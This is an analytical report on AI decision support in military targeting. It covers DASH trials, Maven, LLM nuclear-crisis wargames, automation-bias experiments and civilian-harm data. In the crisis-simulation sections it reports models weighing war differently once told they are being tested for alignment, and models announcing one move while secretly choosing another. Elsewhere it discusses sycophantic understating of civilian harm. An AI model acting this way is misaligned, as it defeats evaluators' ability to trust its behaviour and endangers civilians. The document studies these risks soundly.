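Accounts of DASH-2 differ on the quality of the software's options. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), a general on the programme said that some of them would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts could be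 true, because the human staffs also made mistakes. Henley also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and says a single adjustment would have raised that figure above 90%. The teams had only two weeks to write their software.

Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would fail. Nobody can read all 300, so another program has to choose the few that an officer sees. At four minutes each, checking even ten options would take 40 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write three. Generating options this quickly is most useful when checking them is also quick, or when software can reliably do much of the checking.

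Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports DASH-3 results of 97% for the best of several tools and 48% for typical human performance. The Air Force's account gives no figures for the other tools.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, described more of their limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot parts of them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. In a real headquarters, someone would have to keep doing that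 work as the information changed.

The organisers also had to add weather effects by hand, and the same kind of factor had caused mistakes in DASH-2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. So DASH-3 is good evidence that prepared software can beat hurried people on an unfamiliar problem, but an experienced staff working on its usual problems would be harder to beat.

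In May 2026 the Air Force linked a tool that identified what was on the battlefield with one that matched weapons or other capabilities to it and one that proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reported that an air battle manager told the Air Force his team could complete five or six tasks in the time one had previously taken, but the full analysis was not finished. Chaining tools compounds their mistakes. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time.

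Another DASH trial that summer put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the trial tested whether competing companies' tools could run together on government-owned software, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

### Thunderforge and Chinese research

Thunderforge applies similar ideas to the larger plans of regional headquarters. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced the project in March 2025. Scale AI leads it, working with Anduril and Microsoft. The system is meant to use AI agents to help planners at the commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe draft plans and test them in simulations. Combining language models with simulation makes sense because a simulator can catch some of the impossible orders a model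 produces. The announcement described the system's intended uses but gave no test results.

Chinese researchers are working on the same problem. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. In 2025 it reported that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which the team said would take human planners 48 hours. As in DASH-2, the speed does not show how many of the assessments were right. This research is also weak evidence of what Chinese headquarters use.

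### What language models do inside Maven

In the Maven Smart System, language models work with documents and with the computer-vision models' detections. CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, reports that users can upload files and ask questions about them, set up assistants with access to their organisation's information, and, without writing code, build functions that run on a language model. It also describes a tool that helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

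Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. For example, an analyst might ask which depots have had more lorries at night this month than last. Batir said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Analysts can't check an interpretation of intentions by counting, as they can with the lorries.

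An anonymous official at the same agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS took both figures from Manson's book and cites no test to support them.

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Maven's language functions still ran on Claude when CSIS published its explainer, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun. According to press reports that CSIS cites, US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, and through another Palantir system in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports show that Claude was used, but not whether its answers changed any decisions. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which, if any, Maven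 would use.

In March 2026 a US defence official disclosed that the military might give a generative AI system a list of targets and ask it to rank them, with humans checking the result. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco).

Staff could start checking a ranking by shuffling the list and asking the model again. If a target moves from third place to tenth just because the order of the list changed, its rank is weak evidence of its military importance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) shuffled the answers to two-option questions. The most affected of their eight models chose whichever answer came second 65% of the time, and most of the others showed smaller effects.

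An analyst's request can also change the trade-off between speed and civilian risk. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical strike on a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the software for new options using only aircraft already nearby. The revised plan is faster, but the only suitable bomb has a larger blast radius and puts more civilians at risk. The software flags the added risk and updates its estimate of the harm. They warn that a model could instead understate the harm because the officers seem to want the strike, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

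### Language models in simulated crises

A workable plan can still start a larger war, so researchers have tested what language models do when they play or advise national leaders.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models make decisions for invented countries. All five escalated, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear strikes. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. These studies used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are several generations old.

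In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. Two nuclear-armed states faced each other over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe one to represent an accident.

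| Highest level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The top row may overstate nuclear use, because it also counts threats of strategic attack, which rank above tactical use. In the bottom row, both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents that worsened an already extreme choice, while Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, although the opponent was always another model.

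GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Each model also played only 14 sides in total.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a much larger and simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of options, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

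Jensen and colleagues' results differ from Payne's partly because Payne's figures are for whole games, which lasted roughly 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still well below Payne's figures. His models also faced the consequences of their earlier moves, and they could lose. These differences in set-up may matter a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of Payne's games, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, never chose nuclear use in the test by Jensen and colleagues. The newer version may be more restrained, but the two tests are too different to show that.

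Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in the two countries' nuclear policies.

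### Whether these games predict advice to a staff

One objection to all these studies is that no headquarters would ask a chatbot to run a nuclear crisis. Staff officers would more likely give it access to real documents and instructions written for the job, ask it to summarise reports or draft options, and then edit the result. A model that plays a ruthless leader in a game may be following the convention that players try to win.

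There is good evidence that a model's response depends on how the question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. The game also removed any risk of retaliation, which would be a central concern in most real nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

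Fixed options can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Many of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A staff officer would often suggest similar responses, but the main test did not allow them.

Artificial tests can also make models look safer than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

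The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but when it was included, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. This was mostly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian casualties. A model that passes an openly labelled safety test may therefore weigh the same facts differently in ordinary use. But even without the sentence, Chupilkin's test was a short, artificial question, so it does not show how models would weigh these facts in ordinary military use.

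The objection is strongest against the percentages. Neither Payne's 86% nor the figure of under 2% from Jensen and colleagues is an estimate of how often Claude would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons. The objection is weaker against the finding that answers change with the wording, the deadline or a simple repeat of the question, because military staffs also word prompts differently and work to deadlines. If two officers give the same model the same crisis file and only one receives a plan built around a nuclear threat, their commander's options depend partly on whose draft arrives first.

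A more realistic test would use the complete system that a headquarters plans to install, including its documents, instructions and tools. Experienced officers would work through the same crises with and without it, and researchers would compare the officers' final decisions as well as the software's drafts. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of this kind, and for experts to answer the scenarios from their own study. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 20% of crises is more aggressive than the people it would advise.

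## How a recommendation influences the person who approves it

Before an officer approves a recommendation, the software has usually selected some options, ranked them and perhaps attached a percentage to each. This can change the decision, even if the officer reads everything carefully.

In the earlier example of a rocket launcher near a farmhouse, the options were artillery, a jet and a drone. Another option might be to wait until the launcher drives away and strike it on the road. If the screen doesn't list that, the officer has to think of it quickly and without a prompt. The order of the list can also affect the decision. If it is sorted by speed, artillery comes first, and an officer in a hurry may never look closely at the drone, which is the safest choice for the people in the farmhouse.

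Reviewers may discuss a target if the system labels it "probably a launcher" but accept it without discussion if the system reports 95% confidence. That figure may also be far too high, as it was in the Air Force test described earlier.

The default is whatever happens if the officer does nothing or takes the easiest step. If approving a target takes one click but rejecting it requires a three-minute written explanation, an officer who doubts 20 targets in a shift needs an extra hour to reject them all.

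How much a recommendation influences the person who approves it may depend most on how hard the evidence is to check. Anyone trained to recognise tanks can compare a label with a clear photograph in seconds. But a claim that a man belongs to an armed group may depend on hundreds of phone records and an informant's report from another agency. An officer can read a summary of that evidence in a minute, but finding out whether it is true takes longer.

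### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of mistake that result. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, for example by approving a strike on a lorry carrying pipes because the system identified it as a launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, nobody calls off a strike when a family walks into the target area, because the software didn't mark them and the crew had stopped looking for anything unmarked.

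Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been better.

One mistake is not enough to show either tendency. In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 strikes, 900 on valid targets and 100 on mistaken ones, so approving them all would be correct 900 times. A careful reviewer who stops 50 of the mistaken strikes but also rejects 45 valid ones makes 905 correct decisions. A hurried reviewer who stops only 20 mistaken strikes and rejects the same 45 valid ones makes 875 correct decisions.

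By that count, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad, the hurried reviewer does harm. But a wrongly rejected strike may let a launcher escape, while a wrongly approved one may kill a family. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad as a missed target, stopping 20 wrongful strikes outweighs losing 45 valid ones. An officer who rejects many sound recommendations may therefore be applying a sensible standard.

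### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how future US Army officers respond to good and bad advice. The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took the test in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups similar, they used only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

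Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They then did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft. In the five easier rounds, parts of the aircraft were hard to see, but participants could still work out the answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

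In most rounds, participants received advice after answering and could then keep or change their answer. In the other rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers labeled the advice as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested and trained. They randomly varied whether the advice was right.

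The main results come from the easier rounds with advice labelled as AI.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice when it was given | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The second and fourth rows look inconsistent because they have different denominators. Civilians followed wrong advice 143 times in 1,592 rounds, or 9.0%, but that total seems to include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. If the advice was wrong in about half the rounds, the rate is 143 out of roughly 796, or 18%. The same calculation for the cadets gives 20 out of roughly 258, or 8%. The published probabilities are close to these figures and also adjust for age, sex, practice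 scores, attitudes to AI, and experience with it. On either measure, the cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the civilians.

The 45% and 44% are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call these cases algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. However, they counted a participant as rejecting correct advice whenever the participant did not switch answers. They describe limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis includes about as many rounds as the design would produce without that limit. Many of the people counted as rejecting good advice had probably given the right answer already, so the figures are weak evidence of aversion in either group.

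Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, so some of the civilians' switching may have been reasonable. But skill doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled as thoroughly tested, but whether it was described as human or AI made hardly any difference. The civilians barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were well calibrated, meaning that they trusted a system about as much as its accuracy warranted. A good test record is a reason for trust outside the laboratory, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were no more likely to be right, so cadets changed their answers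 in response to a label that gave them no useful information. A supplier's description of a targeting system could have the same effect on its users if nobody checks it.

The experiment has other limits:

- Cadets are students, and 293 of the 529 whom the course director invited did not complete the survey.
- Identifying an aircraft from three features is much simpler than judging a target, and nobody's life depended on the answer.
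- The test could not detect errors of omission.
- The two groups took the test three years apart, during which many more people began using AI.
- West Point's training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of person who goes there.

Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst using Maven may see the yellow box around an object before forming an opinion about it. The experiment could therefore underestimate how much a recommendation influences people who see it first.

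### Experience, stakes and visible evidence

The civilians came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a larger study of 9,000 adults. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about it, and that they recognize its limits as they learn more.

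This pattern would be a problem for an army that gives everyone a one-hour introduction to AI. But the main measure was how often people switched answers, which includes switching from a wrong answer to a right one. The study also had few experts, as only 25 participants correctly answered both questions of a short quiz about AI. People switched more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and less often if they had done well during practice.

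Trust also depends on the stakes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated a series of imaginary AI systems that differed in purpose, precision, human control, expected deaths and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

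These officers were rating descriptions, and an officer who distrusts AI in a survey may still approve its recommendations during a night shift. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study, came closer to testing that decision. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

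*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software. The difference was especially large when a strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

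This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. However, people can prefer human sources and still trust both humans and software too much. If only half of the strikes proposed by each source were justified, and participants approved 80% of those from humans and 70% of those from software, they would be more sceptical of the software but still approve far too many of its strikes. Participants also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

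In an Australian experiment, AI advice made no measurable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to protect a patrol with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot the stranger by clicking the mouse. The stranger might be holding an object such as a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

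The object the stranger held often affected how well the cadets decided. In one set of clips, they made more mistakes when the object was a camera than when it was a rifle. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect, but with only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. The cadets could also see the object for themselves, so the result is more relevant to a soldier watching a video than to an officer reviewing a score based on phone records. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched more on harder images, which also suggests that advice has more influence when people can't easily check it.

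### Patriot and Aegis

Two older air defence systems show the dangers of trusting a machine too much and of ignoring correct information from one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of Patriot's 11 launches in the war, according to Breaking Defense.

The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot system classified their aircraft as an enemy missile. Breaking Defense reports that the batteries were in automatic mode, so they would fire unless a person intervened. The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, says instead that the Patriot crew decided to fire. They had about a minute to decide, their screen showed a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic identification request. On this account, a person approved the launch and made an error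 of commission. The inquiry also blamed the classification criteria, the crew's training and problems with the identification equipment, so too much trust in the system was only part of the cause.

A Patriot battery shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that Patriot becomes "a de facto fully automated system" when its crew is poorly trained (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017). Crew members who can't tell when the system is wrong have no reason to use their power to stop it.

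In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The US Navy's 1988 investigation supports the narrower claim that the crew disregarded or misread what was on their screens, which is not quite the same as overruling a recommendation. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing on a commercial route and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for a fighter. Aegis had supplied correct data, but people had to work out what kind of aircraft it was.

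In their earlier study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to differences between the two services. The Army's rules and training for Patriot favoured the machine, while the Navy's for Aegis favoured human judgement. Armed forces can instil too much or too little trust in a system before anyone uses it. The Navy's approach did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster, so relying more on human judgement is not a complete solution.

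### How long each target gets

The Patriot crew had about a minute. The average time available for reviewing a target is easy to calculate:

Average review time = reviewers × working hours / targets

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If 20 people each spent 12 hours reviewing that many targets, they would have 240 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per target. The number of reviewers and their hours are assumptions, and small changes to them make a large difference to the result.

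| Situation | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 20 people review 1,000 targets in 12 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| The same, but two people must check each target separately | 7.2 minutes each |
| The same, but only five of the 20 are free to review | 3.6 minutes |
| 300 targets arrive in one hour for all 20 people | 4 minutes |

Some reviews can also be much longer than the average. Suppose that analysts prepared 800 of the 1,000 targets before the war, perhaps over several weeks. If the 20 reviewers spend two minutes on each of those, confirming that nothing has changed, they have 64 minutes for each of the other 200. A short final review may be adequate for a well-prepared target, but it is dangerous if the file lists a building as a barracks and the building has since become a school, because two minutes may not be enough to find that out.

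A short approval time alone doesn't prove that nobody examined a target. How much checking people did at every stage, and how recently, is what matters. The reported 20 seconds per name for Lavender is also disputed. The West Point study, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, says the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong.

In a civilian experiment reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had marked, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or on mistakes the system was likely to make. An officer who reviews targets this way may catch more errors but will give some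 targets almost no attention.

### Less checking and loss of skill

Even people with enough time may check less as they get used to a system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check information. Software could make double-checking easier by putting several sources on one screen, but it could also lead officers to assume that the system "already cross-checks everything".

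The problem grows when several people share the work. Suppose three people review each target in turn. If each catches half of the mistakes that reach them, 12.5% of mistakes get through. If each catches only 10% because they rely on the software and the other two reviewers, 73% get through, even though each of those targets has three approvals on record.

A good track record can make automation bias worse. The West Point study cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In their earlier study, Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in calls and emails. Most experiments are too short to produce such comfort. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes,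 while an officer may use the same targeting system for months.

Frequent false warnings can also lead people to dismiss real ones. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages. Operators had to press P to continue, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Because the messages rarely indicated a problem, operators also pressed P during real malfunctions, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Officers could develop the same habit if a targeting system produced many false warnings about civilians.

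People may also lose the skill they need to catch a mistake. An analyst who only approves labels gets less practice at searching an unmarked image. If jamming or a broken connection then disables the software, the unit has to rely on a skill it has neglected. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that relying on these systems could leave armed forces less able to cope with a failure.

Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry, moral deskilling. Deciding whether a strike is justified takes practice at noticing what matters and weighing it. Officers who regularly leave this to software may become worse at it. They may also find it comforting to share the blame with a machine, which gives them another reason to accept its recommendations. These arguments are plausible, but the Australian experiment lasted only a few minutes and could not test them. To do so, armed forces would have to follow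 the same officers for years and regularly test their judgment without the software.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

Critics of these systems argue that human approval gradually loses its meaning. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, judgement may become a matter of procedure. The officer still has the authority to refuse a recommendation but lacks the time or information to know when to do so.

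Supporters reply that trained people with good procedures can make better decisions with software than without it. An officer who spends less time collecting data can spend more time thinking about the target. A system may also detect a civilian whom a tired analyst missed.

The experiments suggest that people don't simply approve whatever a machine recommends. Cadets who received wrong advice followed it in only about one case in 12, and the Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes based on software than on human intelligence. But these results don't show that either group made better decisions with the software. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians, and participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The Australian experiment compared decisions made with and without AI labels, and even correct labels did not clearly improve those decisions.

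AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes healthcare tests in which AI made people perform slightly better in some cases and much worse in others. Experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them. If the same is true of targeting, a system could help on most days and still contribute to a disaster when it fails.

Both positions can therefore be right in different headquarters. An officer is most likely to make a real decision when they can see the evidence, have time to examine it and can refuse without much trouble. Approval is most likely to become a formality late in a long shift, when the software has been right for weeks and the evidence is a score that nobody in the room can check. Published experiments with military personnel have barely tested such conditions, so their reassuring results don't carry over to them.

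Shereshevsky also argues that targeting software could increase destruction even if officers reviewed every target perfectly. The law of armed conflict permits forces to attack lawful military targets but does not require them to attack every one. In the past, forces often attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, partly because they could not find or prepare more. If software generates 50 lawful targets a day instead of 100 a year, officers may approve each one for good reasons and together cause far more destruction than any of them would have chosen. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and acknowledges that some armies might cause similar destruction without the software.

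## What use in war has shown about speed, accuracy and civilian harm

Wartime use has shown that software can greatly speed up parts of targeting. Its effect on accuracy and civilians is much harder to measure, because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes they used it to help plan.

### How much faster

The best-known evidence for speed is still the claim that about 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises matched a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the smaller team had done better.

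This comparison covers only the staff of the targeting cells. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes thousands of other people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists before a war. A cell of 20 relies on their work too. Other computing and communications technology also improved after 2003, so AI doesn't account for the whole saving in staff. The comparison also doesn't count mistakes. When a cell picks the wrong building in an exercise, nobody is killed and the cell looks just as productive.

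In the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. They had struck 5,500 by 11 March, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon's AI chief said the total reached 13,000 in 38 days, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives that number for the first month. On either count, US forces hit two to three times as many targets on the first day as on an average day.

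The first-day figure depends on the supply of aircraft and missiles and on years of planning, as well as on software. The United States had been preparing targets for a war with Iran for decades, and staff added hundreds more in the weeks before the war began. Outsiders don't know how many of the 1,000 targets Maven found, how many it only ranked, and how many the staff would have had ready without it. The number of targets also differs from the number of strikes. By 11 March, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

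None of these numbers shows whether the strikes achieved their purpose. Almost nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven may have worked well at the tactical level, but national leaders could not judge from a longer list of destroyed targets whether Iran would give in.

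### Somalia before and after Maven

US special forces in Somalia began using Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017, according to Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation published in November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compared the two years before the models came into use with the two years after. The death rates in the third row are calculated from the figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

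| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The change in the last row is less certain, because one in seven of the 64 strikes is only about nine, so the difference between the two periods could easily be due to chance.

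The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that US airstrikes in Somalia rose from 14 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Maven was meant to find more targets, so strikes would be expected to rise if it worked, but a change in the rules could have had the same effect. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, and commanders there no longer needed near certainty that a strike would spare civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said in the same article that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically" and that this led to strikes that would not have happened before. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors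 more.

The figures can't separate these causes, because the "before" period combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones. A better comparison would start in March 2017, so that the looser rules applied both before and after Maven arrived. Even that comparison would be crude, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software.

The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US forces have killed 91 to 167 civilians, counting only incidents that the US has confirmed or that at least two credible sources reported. The range is 244 to 407 if every local allegation is included. US forces acknowledge five civilian deaths. Part of the gap may come from differences over who counts as a civilian, because Bolduc said that in some areas commanders could treat any man of military age as a target if he was with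 suspected militants.

Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That conclusion is fair, but the data do not show that Maven caused the increase in harm, and Shabibi acknowledges other possible causes. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

### Strikes in Syria and Iraq

Individual strikes can show more about what the software did. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. A man called Barakat was about 300 metres away, on his way home from work at an olive press with two friends. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Barakat's friends and blew off his right arm.

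If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A person made that judgement during the raid. Without the software, the vehicle might have driven past unnoticed. Better image recognition would not have helped unless it could also show that the men were farm workers. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

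The US military cannot say whether software was involved in a strike that killed a civilian in Iraq in 2024. On the night of 2 February, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

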